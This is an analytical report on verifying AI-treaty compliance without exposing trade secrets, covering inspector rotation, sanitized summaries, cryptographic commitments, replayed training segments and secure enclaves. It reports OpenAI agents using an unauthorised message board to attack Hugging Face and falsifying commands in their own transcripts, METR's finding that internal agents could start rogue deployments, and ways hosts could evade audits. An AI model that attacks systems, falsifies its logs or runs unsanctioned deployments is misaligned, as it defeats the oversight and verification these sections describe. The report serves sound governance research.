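To benefit from rotation, the host also has to assign each inspector a separate set of records and limit the most valuable short ones to as few people as possible. If each inspector serves two months and reads whatever the job requires, all six pairs will open the current configuration file. The host then gets the result in the top row of the table while believing it has the one in the bottom row. One sensible arrangement would have two long-serving inspectors read the settings and the architecture while the other staff rotate through the tools and the data pipeline.

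The model assumes that leakers act alone, which is doubtful when a rival state sends the inspectors. If four of the twelve report to the same government and each has seen a different sixth of the records, together they have seen two-thirds. Under the square rule that is worth (2/3)², or 0.44, compared with 0.11 if they couldn't combine their knowledge. The host would do better to show inspectors from the same country the same sixth.

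It also assumes that every inspector is equally likely to leak. Vetting twelve people takes more work than vetting two, and if rushed vetting raised the average inspector's chance of leaking from 1% to 2%, the expected loss in the middle row would double to 0.04. But a permanent inspector gives a rival's intelligence service years to find and recruit her. I know of no evidence that shows which effect is larger, so neither should influence the choice much.

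Dividing the records weakens the audit because some violations show up only when a person compares two documents, such as a data log and a purchase order for chips. If those documents are assigned to the six sets at random, the chance that the same inspector sees both is only about one in six. The inspectors could share their notes, but that would expose each of them to more of the secrets.

New inspectors need time to learn where things are. If that takes three weeks, an inspector who stays two months spends about a third of her visit on it, while one who stays a year spends about 6%. The host's engineers also have to explain their systems to each new inspector, and practical know-how is most likely to leak during those conversations.

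### Evidence from accounting

Accounting firms have long served competing clients, and accountants have studied both shared auditors and rotation. *Shared auditors in mergers and acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Litov and colleagues, 2016) examined takeovers of public companies. In nearly a quarter of them, the buyer and the target had used the same audit firm before the deal. Buyers in those deals paid lower premiums, and when the deal became public, their share prices did better and the targets' did worse. The pattern was stronger when the same local office had audited both companies.

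The auditor may have passed information about the target to the buyer, despite the profession's strict confidentiality rules and how much auditors have to lose. But the study observed only prices, so it has no direct evidence of a leak. Two companies with the same auditor may also keep their accounts in more similar ways, which would help a buyer judge the target more accurately without any leak. The difference between offices may point to a leak, since staff in one office are more likely to talk or to have worked for both clients, but they are also more likely to apply the same habits to both sets of accounts.

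Some clients behave as if they fear such leaks. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice*, found that competitors with more proprietary information to protect are less likely to share an auditor. An AI company has less choice, because few organisations can evaluate its models. If it insisted on an evaluator that had never worked for a rival, it might have to use one with no experience.

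The evidence on rotation concerns the quality of audits. American rules make the lead partner on a public company's audit step down after five years, so that familiarity with the client doesn't lead to leniency. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential data from the American audit regulator and found no decline in quality as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audit teams worked more hours early in a partner's term than late in it, which fits the idea that new partners have to learn about the client. An earlier Chinese study, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014), was more favourable to rotation. It found that auditors corrected more errors in accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first.

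Neither study measured leaks. The Chinese result may mean that a partner works harder when she knows a successor will soon check her files. An inspectorate could get that effect by having a second team repeat a small part of each audit, without replacing anyone every two months. Accounting firms reduce the disruption of rotation by changing the partner and keeping much of the team, and an inspectorate could likewise replace one member of a pair at a time. The remaining inspector would show the newcomer around, so the host's engineers would have less to explain.

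### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars an inspector from working for the host's rivals for a time after an inspection, which delays the use of what she knows. At the half-life of 7.4 months given earlier, a secret keeps 57% of its value after six months, 33% after a year and 11% after two years.

OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessors include cool-off periods. Courts use a narrower restriction. The Californian model order bars anyone who has seen the other side's most confidential technical information from helping to write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. An expert can still take any job, but can't do the task in which the secrets would be most useful. An AI inspector could similarly join a rival to work on safety tests and agree to stay off its pretraining team for a year. The rival could easily ignore this boundary, since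 colleagues on different teams talk to each other.

Suppose that the host or the inspectorate pays an inspector her $400,000 salary during a year's cooling-off period. If she has a 1% chance of passing on a log worth $18.5 million in her next job, the expected loss is $185,000, and a year's delay saves about $125,000 of it, which is less than her salary. For a training method worth $200 million, the delay saves about $1.35 million, so the payment is clearly worthwhile. Both calculations assume that the leak would happen through her next job. A cooling-off period does nothing to prevent her from leaking the information by phone the day after the inspection. The restriction makes most sense for practical skill, which an inspector can pass on properly only by working with a rival's engineers.

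In California, where most leading American laboratories have their headquarters, such a promise may not bind the inspector. State law voids nearly all contracts that stop people from practising their profession. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court applied this law to an accountant whose agreement had barred him for 18 months from working for clients he had served. A host could make the evaluation firm promise not to send the inspector to a rival, but if she resigned and joined the rival, the host might only be able to sue her for theft of trade secrets, and it would have to prove that she had used one.

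An international treaty could override that law for its own inspectors. But the treaty would be hard to enforce against an inspector who returned to a government post in a rival state. She could brief a laboratory's engineers without taking a job there, and only her government could check whether she had.

Combining rotation with cooling-off periods also increases the number of inspectors needed. Five hosts with twelve inspectors each need 60 people at a time. If each inspector serves for a year and then waits for a year, the inspectorate needs 120, all of whom must understand large training runs well enough to notice a false record. Two permanent inspectors at each host would require ten people in total. The inspectorate could avoid much of the waiting by hiring inspectors for a whole career, because few would then seek work at a laboratory. The OPCW, by contrast, normally limits staff to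 seven years. A career inspector would pose less risk to the host, but after ten years away from building models she might no longer understand what she was reading unless the inspectorate gave her models of its own to train.

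## Writing and checking sanitized summaries

Any inspector who reads the host's original records could leak them. The host can limit how many inspectors read the originals by giving most of them a sanitized summary, which describes the records but leaves out commercially or militarily sensitive detail. Inspectors who read only the summary have less to leak, but they rely on whoever wrote it, so they need some way to check it against records they aren't allowed to see.

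### Who writes the summary

If the host writes the summary, no outsider has to open the originals, but the host can leave out evidence of a violation. If an inspector writes it, she has to read the originals first, so the summary protects the host's know-how only from her colleagues and the public. Most AI evaluations in 2026 take the second approach, with an evaluator studying confidential material and then publishing a report from which the company has removed some of that material.

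As a compromise, the host can write the summary and a few outsiders can compare it with the originals. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. It found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR also obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. An inspectorate could similarly let two people see the originals while everyone else works from the summary. The whole inspectorate would then rely on those two people, so it should write down in advance what they have to test.

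### Taking out values, names and code

The host can replace an exact value with a range, as long as the range still shows whether the run complied with the rule. If the limit on a run is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶" is too wide because it includes values on both sides of the limit. The host could instead report "below 5 × 10²⁵", which shows compliance without giving a rival a lower bound.

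The host can replace names with codes, such as "dataset 14" instead of a supplier's name. It should use the same code for the same thing throughout, so the inspector can tell if a dataset used in May is the one that failed a check in March. It should also number the datasets at random, because numbering them by date or size would reveal some of the detail it removed.

Code is the hardest material to summarize. An engineer may honestly describe a script as removing every forbidden document when a mistake in it lets some through. An inspector who reads only the description learns what the engineer intended. To find out whether the script really removes every forbidden document, she needs to read it or test it with her own examples.

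### From a loss curve to two sentences

A loss curve can give away the length of the run, the learning-rate schedule and how often training failed. The obvious way to sanitize one is to keep the picture and remove the numbers from the axes. The host might rescale the loss L so that it starts at 1 and ends at 0:

y = (L − L_end) / (L_start − L_end).

A reader may be able to undo this rescaling. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the loss starts near ln 100,000, or 11.5. Once the host releases the model, outsiders may be able to estimate the final loss by testing it on ordinary text. If they get 1.9, a height of 0.1 on the plot corresponds to a loss of 1.9 + 0.1 × (11.5 − 1.9), or 2.86. The rescaling also preserves the curve's shape, including any steep drop that shows when the engineers cut the learning rate.

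Companies don't always keep loss figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz notes with approval. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so anyone can convert one into the other. A single figure for each model reveals much less about how the company trained it than a full loss curve would.

It is safer to replace the curve with the few facts that the rule requires. Under a rule that limits computation, the inspector has to know that the declared run was a single run and that the total includes work thrown away after restarts. The log of an imaginary run might look like this:

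| Segment | Starting weights | Last step reached | Steps later discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 41,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | Checkpoint from step 40,000 | 88,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | Checkpoint from step 86,000 | 131,300 | 1,300 |
| 4 | Checkpoint from step 130,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

The chips computed 205,000 steps, of which the host discarded 5,000, or 2.4%. The summary could read: "This was one continuous run from random weights, with three restarts. The host discarded less than 3% of the work." To support the claim that the run was continuous, the host adds cryptographic fingerprints of the weights at each restart. The weights that begin segment 2 must have the same fingerprint as the checkpoint saved at step 40,000, and the same check applies at each later restart. The inspector can compare fingerprints without seeing any weights.

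The inspector can no longer see a sudden jump in the loss in the middle of a segment, which might mean the host had changed the data or brought in weights from another model. She also can't tell why the engineers restarted. They may have gone back because the loss spiked or because the model had begun to deceive its users, and a safety auditor would care far more about the deception. The host could give a reason for each restart from a short agreed list without revealing much know-how.

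If the rule concerns only total computation, the host can leave out even the number of restarts and report just the limit on discarded work.

### Harmless figures that combine

A host can protect each figure carefully and still reveal a secret when a reader puts two of them together. Imagine that it reports 6 × 10²⁵ operations to show that a run stayed below a limit, and in another document reports 2 × 10¹³ training tokens to show how much text it searched for forbidden material. From the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, a reader can then calculate N, the number of weights (also called parameters) used for each of the D tokens:

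N ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 2 × 10¹³) = 5 × 10¹¹.

The model has about 500 billion active parameters, although the host never disclosed its size. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, which in some designs are only part of the total. If a storage record shows that the weights fill four terabytes at two bytes each, the model has two trillion weights in all. The reader then knows that the model uses a quarter of its weights for each token, an architectural choice that a rival could test.

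Inspectors can also use the total to work out how efficiently the chips ran. In an earlier example, 20,000 chips could perform at most 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Dividing the total of 6 × 10²⁵ by that maximum gives a utilisation of about 38%. A host that had kept this figure secret by proving only that its utilisation was below 64% would reveal it by publishing the total.

Rounding the figures helps, but a reader can still narrow down the model's size:

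| What the host discloses | What a reader can infer about active parameters |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations and 2 × 10¹³ tokens | About 500 billion |
| The same figures, each rounded to one digit | 370 to 720 billion |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and 10 to 30 trillion tokens | 56 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| Fewer than 10²⁶ operations, with no token count | No range, only an upper limit on N × D |

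The uncertainties multiply. In the third row, the operations could vary by a factor of 10 and the tokens by a factor of 3, so the estimate of N could vary by a factor of 30.

Wide ranges also make the summary harder to check. An inspector can use the same arithmetic to catch a lie, because if the host states the operations, tokens and parameters separately and they don't roughly fit the formula, at least one is probably wrong. But when each range is very wide, almost any false figure will fit.

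The host can manage the risk by keeping one list of every figure it has given to any inspector, regulator or journalist. Before releasing another, it calculates how closely a reader could estimate each secret on the inventory using all the figures together. The calculation has to include public information too, such as the number of chips shown in a purchase record.

### Fixing the records before anyone asks

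A host that learns the inspector's questions early can edit its records to suit them. It should therefore hand over commitments to the records before the inspector chooses what to ask, preferably every day during the run.

An ordinary fingerprint doesn't hide a short record. If a setting has only 64 plausible values, a reader can compute the fingerprint of each and see which matches. To prevent this, the host attaches a long random number to every record before computing its fingerprint, and reveals the number only when it opens that record.

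The host also needs to reveal one record without revealing the rest. It can arrange the fingerprints in pairs, compute a new fingerprint from each pair, and repeat this until only one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. It gives the inspector that last fingerprint at the start. To prove later that one record belonged to a set of about a million, it shows her the record, its random number and 20 intermediate fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. She uses these to recompute the last fingerprint and checks that it matches the one she already holds.

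### Spot checks against the originals

Once the records are fixed, the inspector can pick statements in the summary at random and have someone compare them with the originals. If she has 60 of 600 statements checked and the host falsified 30, the chance of missing every false one is only about 4%, but if the host falsified just one, the chance of missing it is 90%. Because the verdict may depend on a single figure, she should always have the statements that decide it checked and sample only the rest.

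Checking 60 statements also means opening a tenth of the originals. To limit the exposure, one person can make all the comparisons and tell her colleagues only whether each statement matched. She should reveal her choice of statements as late as possible.

This procedure finds false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, an inspector has to start from a different record, ideally one the host didn't prepare for her, and check whether each item in it appears in the material she received.

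### Six days at OpenAI

The best public example of such a check is in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of the researchers work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They had a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission, and transcripts of individual agents' actions. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

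The researchers didn't have such a complete set at first. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July and selected about 285 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the break-in. In their first draft, the researchers asked how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. Their second draft listed gaps in the data. OpenAI then invited them for two more days in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 different transcripts.

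The last visit corrected at least one misunderstanding. The researchers had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. An inspector should therefore ask how the host selected the records as well as whether they are genuine. The visits also suggest that it helps to give the host a written account of any gaps, since OpenAI twice responded to a written draft with more data. If OpenAI had refused, an inspector without a right to return would have had to publish with the gaps.

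A genuine transcript can still contain false information if the agent that produced it falsified part of it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified, though every case they found was an obvious small test. A host could summarize such a transcript honestly and still mislead the inspector. If a model can access its own logs, the host should compute the commitments on a machine that the model can't access.

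OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they weren't sure of. They used square brackets for other removals, including half of one agent's name and some context about how the main model was trained and used.

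Readers can see where the text has changed and often why, but they can't judge the exact wording of a paraphrased thought. That wording matters when the question is whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules.

The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. That assurance covers only the agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose during training. A detail about training could therefore be unimportant to the conclusions but still be what another researcher would most want to know.

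A separate note on each redaction would be more useful. It could give the kind of information removed, the reason for removing it, whether the inspector saw the information and whether any conclusion depends on it. For example: "The host removed the token count. The inspector saw it, and her finding on total computation does not depend on it." If the inspector never saw the count and so couldn't confirm the total, readers could learn this from the note and trust the finding less. The notes themselves could reveal secrets, so the host would have to check them against its list of disclosed figures.

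### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, followed a procedure that gave companies less control over the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

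This order helps the evaluator, because the companies had to rule on the facts before they saw the public argument METR would base on them. METR reached the unflattering conclusion that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust.

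The companies could still have facts about themselves removed or made anonymous. Anonymity among four companies is weak, because each can rule itself out and is left with three candidates. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

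Each company also had the right to leave silently at any point before it approved the release of any of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether anyone else took part and left. This right may have been necessary to get competitors to volunteer. In a treaty, it would defeat the purpose of inspection, since a host could withdraw as soon as it expected a bad result. The inspectorate should at least announce that an audit has begun.

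Some evaluations still gave the company more control. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers clearly have a role in spotting confidential information, but it is less clear why protecting trade secrets would require approval from communications staff, whose job is to look after the company's reputation.

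### Facts that OpenAI must attest

An attestation is a formal statement in which the host vouches for a fact, usually one that the inspector can't fully check. For example, OpenAI attested to Wijk and colleagues that the transcripts they received were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence to the contrary.

Under the agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI has confirmed that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

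This rule is reasonable in that an employee may be wrong or may mention a trade secret in passing, and a published remark can't be taken back. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether readers learn any fact that exists only in its employees' memories. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored a warning and no log recorded it, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. They would learn more if Apollo were allowed to say what the missing statement was about.

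Attestations also work less well between states. A company that signs a false one risks lawsuits and losing its customers' trust, but an official who signs one for a rival government may be following orders. The inspectorate can make a false statement easier to expose by requiring the official to attach the fingerprint of a particular record to it. Anyone who later obtains the record can then show that the host held it when the official signed.

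Apollo Research's redaction terms are fairly strong on paper. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning is detectable. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In its announcement, Apollo describes the right to explain its conditions and limits as essential to the pilot. However, if a finding is both unfavourable and confidential, Apollo may be able to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it.

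Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, though OpenAI can request redactions in advance. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. A worrying result about a model in internal use would therefore stay out of the public report, even if it revealed nothing about how OpenAI had built the model.

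### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

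Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But a contract seen by Reuters allowed a company to bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

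The companies' main reason for wanting to approve reports is sound, since a published report reaches every competitor at once. It justifies letting a company mark particular passages and explain why they are sensitive, but not letting it approve the whole report. A new evaluator may well fail to recognise a trade secret, though Anthropic could point it out without controlling the rest of the text.

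Critics believe such power will protect more than secrets. Mother Jones argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is investigated. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

No public case shows a company using a redaction to hide a bad finding, and the reports on rogue deployments and the Hugging Face attack contain plenty of embarrassing material. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful removal might leave no trace. There is better evidence that evaluators soften their own drafts. METR says that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Wijk and colleagues say that their drafting and editing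 were influenced by concern that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Readers can't learn about such choices from a note on redactions, which covers only what was removed at a company's request. Both teams stand by their conclusions. Neither took payment from the companies, so the pressure came from the need to keep good relations with them.

Treaty inspectors would feel less of this pressure if they had a legal right to return, but they would probably face harder disputes over redactions. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. To settle disputes between inspectors and hosts, states would need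 a panel that the host doesn't appoint. Its members should read the unredacted version at the host's site because they could leak it too.

The treaty should also say what happens if the host refuses to show the panel a passage. If a claim depends on that passage, the inspector should report the claim as unverified. The host could then keep its secret, but it would not get a finding that it had complied.

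## Running automated checks that return only pass or fail

Checking a summary against the original records still requires someone from outside the host to read some of them. In a pass-or-fail check, a program reads the host's confidential records instead. It runs on an isolated computer, tests the records against the rule and reports to the inspector only whether they passed.

The basic procedure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs without seeing anyone's models, data or hyperparameters.

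### From the first commitment to the verdict

The two treaty rules from the earlier examples, a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a ban on certain virus sequences, can illustrate this kind of check. During the run, the host saves its training code and settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and regular checkpoints. It sends the inspector a commitment to each of these and keeps the files.

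After the run, the inspector chooses what to test. She might pick ten pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and some of the data. To help her choose, the host may have to tell her a little about the run, such as how far the weights moved between one checkpoint and the next.

The host then brings the chosen files to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The inspector supplies the fingerprints she received earlier, and the cluster checks that the host's files match them. It then loads the first checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training steps that the host recorded, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If the two match, the recorded settings and data do lead from the first checkpoint to the second.

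The cluster can now test the rules themselves. It calculates the total number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, and reports only whether the total is below 10²⁶. It can check a bound on utilisation in the same way. For the virus sequences, it searches the data for every sequence on the list. Shavit suggests that programs could also check what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning, or whether the finished model scores above an agreed level on a benchmark.

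If every test succeeds, the cluster outputs "passed". Otherwise it outputs "failed" and an investigation begins. Investigators will probably have to read the records to find out what went wrong, so the procedure protects a host's secrets only while the host keeps passing.

Finally, the host will want proof that nothing remains in the cluster's memory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a test in which someone fills the entire memory with random data and then asks the machine to return randomly chosen pieces quickly. A machine that had secretly kept the host's files would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that the test takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips but hours for built-in solid-state drives, which is a good reason to leave the drives out of the cluster.

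### What it costs to repeat part of a run

Two runs of the same training steps rarely give exactly the same weights, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences accumulate. The cluster therefore has to allow small differences from the recorded result. If the weights moved 10 units between two checkpoints and the repeated run ends 0.2 units from the recorded result, the error is 2%. The two sides have to agree beforehand on a tolerance tight enough to catch cheating but loose enough to avoid most false accusations. Even if an honest segment fails only once in a thousand tests, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of producing at least one false failure.

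Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector has to repeat only a sample. For example, a run on 20,000 chips for 90 days might be divided by its checkpoints into 1,000 equal segments. Repeating ten of them would take 1% of the original computation, or 18,000 chip-days, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 200 similar chips for 90 days. If the run cost $300 million, the repeated part would cost about $3 million.

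The cluster can't be much smaller, because it has to hold the model. Common training methods store several extra numbers for every weight, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 terabytes during training. That fills 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The host also has to keep all the checkpoints until the audit, and 1,000 of them take up 16 petabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce the storage, but each segment would take longer to repeat.

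Ten segments are also a small sample. If the host cheated in a tenth of the segments, the inspector has a 65% chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 1% chance if it cheated in a single segment. She needs a test that takes less compute than a full repeat, so that she can run it on every segment and choose which ones to repeat in full.

### Testing what a model has just memorized

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed such a test from a habit of language models. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the host claims that it used certain documents in the seventh segment, the advantage on those documents should jump at the checkpoint that ends the seventh segment. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure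 is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

The inspector's program only has to calculate the loss on four samples, each about 1% of the documents in a segment. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original training computation. Repeating any segments the inspector selects requires additional computation.

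Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then faked the records in several ways, such as joining the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. Inventing intermediate checkpoints smoothed the jump and kept the loss curve looking normal, but the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test. The test also detected listed data that the model had never trained on, even when it made up only 5% of a segment.

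Secretly adding data was harder to catch. The memorization test can't detect it, because the inspector doesn't know which extra documents to test. But extra data made the weights move unusually far, and repeating the suspicious segments exposed the difference. This worked when the researchers added 5% of computer code, or 50% more web text, to a single segment. They say it would miss a modest addition in a few segments, and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. This weakness would make a ban on virus sequences hard to enforce, since a violator might need only a small amount of forbidden text.

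The method also makes it hard for a host to invent a second, innocent-looking training history that produces the same model. The host has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. If it later replaces even one document, the fingerprint and the entire data order change, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it learns, so the host can't fix the data in advance. Evaluators such as Apollo Research are most concerned about that stage of training.

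Choi and colleagues assumed that the inspector could see all the data, weights and code, and left confidentiality to future work. They suggested using the isolated cluster that Shavit had described, but neither they nor Shavit built one. They also confirmed the memorization effect on public checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. The effect grew stronger with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but weakened near the end of training as the learning rate fell.

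### Looking for work the host didn't declare

A perfect record of one run doesn't show whether the same chips also carried out a second run. Even a small share of a data centre's computing capacity could support significant hidden work. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in one proposed treaty.

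Shavit proposes that each chip save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors later examine a random selection of chips, and the host must produce a matching training record for every fingerprint they find. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. The same chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would require about 770 inspections a year. Inspectors learn little from the fingerprints themselves, but the scheme needs security features that many chips already in use lack.

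*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes three technical ways to detect undeclared work. The first uses security features built into the chips, much as Shavit proposed. The second uses separate devices, called network taps, to intercept the data that chips exchange. The third uses sensors to measure signals such as power use while a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that states could probably get around all three until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are much closer to ready, but interviews can also pass on the tacit knowledge that a host hoped to protect by automating the audit.

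*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. If the inspector asks, the host must show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The method establishes what the computers exchanged with the outside world, but determining whether the work was legal requires another test.

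A current sensor reveals even less know-how than a network tap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that chips drew during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When forbidden training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

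The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, one monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year, though a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. More seriously, if the host secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

These sensors can enforce a ban on training but can't show what a permitted run trained on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that even the distinction between training and the computation that follows it may become unreliable, because models increasingly gain ability from the latter and the two may come to look alike.

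### A trusted cluster for two rivals

Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run the trusted cluster, or that host and inspector could oversee it together. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open problem. Building them is difficult because nobody can inspect an advanced chip thoroughly enough to rule out sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who made a malicious chip by changing how they treated the silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout.

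Nuclear inspectors have worked on a simpler version of this problem for decades. Computers called information barriers can measure a warhead and reveal only whether it is genuine, so that the design stays secret. But Cankaya reports that thirty years of attempts to build electronics both sides can trust have failed for anything more complex than very simple chips. A machine that repeats the training of a large language model is far more complex than those chips.

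Cankaya's overview describes a setup with three isolated computers inside the host's data centre, so the host and the inspector do not have to trust the same machine. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the last. All three computers receive the same records and run the same test, and no verdict is released until they agree.

The agreed verdict is still sent as light pulses, and a malicious machine could hide a message in their timing or shape. The host's equipment therefore converts the light to electricity and back, then sends it on at a time the machine doesn't control. A copy goes back to the inspector's computer, which can confirm that the host hasn't changed the verdict.

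Each side can also use fast chips that it doesn't trust, along with a simple computer that it does. The computer gives the chips the starting data but not the recorded result, then compares their output with that result itself. The chips can't fake a match because they never receive the recorded result.

The design is a working draft, and readers are invited to find its mistakes. It requires different machines to reach identical results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya showed that software can imitate the rounding of several Nvidia chips and reproduce a language model's inference exactly. A commenter on the overview objected that training is much harder, because every library, custom program and part of the data pipeline would have to behave identically, and any software update could break the match. Cankaya replied that determinism is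 already normal, at least in inference. He would probably start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. That order makes sense for a treaty as a whole, but it means the design can't yet replace an inspector who audits a training run.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a more practical form of isolation. This protected part of a chip hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded. An inspector can check the signature remotely and then trust the verdict without seeing the data.

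*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses an enclave to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company doing the training divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between blocks, and hands over fingerprints of those values. The customer later chooses a small region, such as a few layers over a few training steps, and the enclave repeats only that part of the training, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model. An inspector could take the customer's place, but would still have to decide which regions to choose and what to conclude if only some pass.

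In a review of the technology, Gloria Z is enthusiastic about its uses but says its biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. Attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by tapping the connection between processor and memory, by exploiting shortcuts that make processors faster, and by changing the voltage to cause errors. A host that owns the chips would have months of undisturbed access to them, which is ideal for such attacks. The chip's manufacturer could also misuse its keys to sign a false attestation for any program. The leading manufacturers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, so China would have little reason to trust their attestations in a treaty with the United States.

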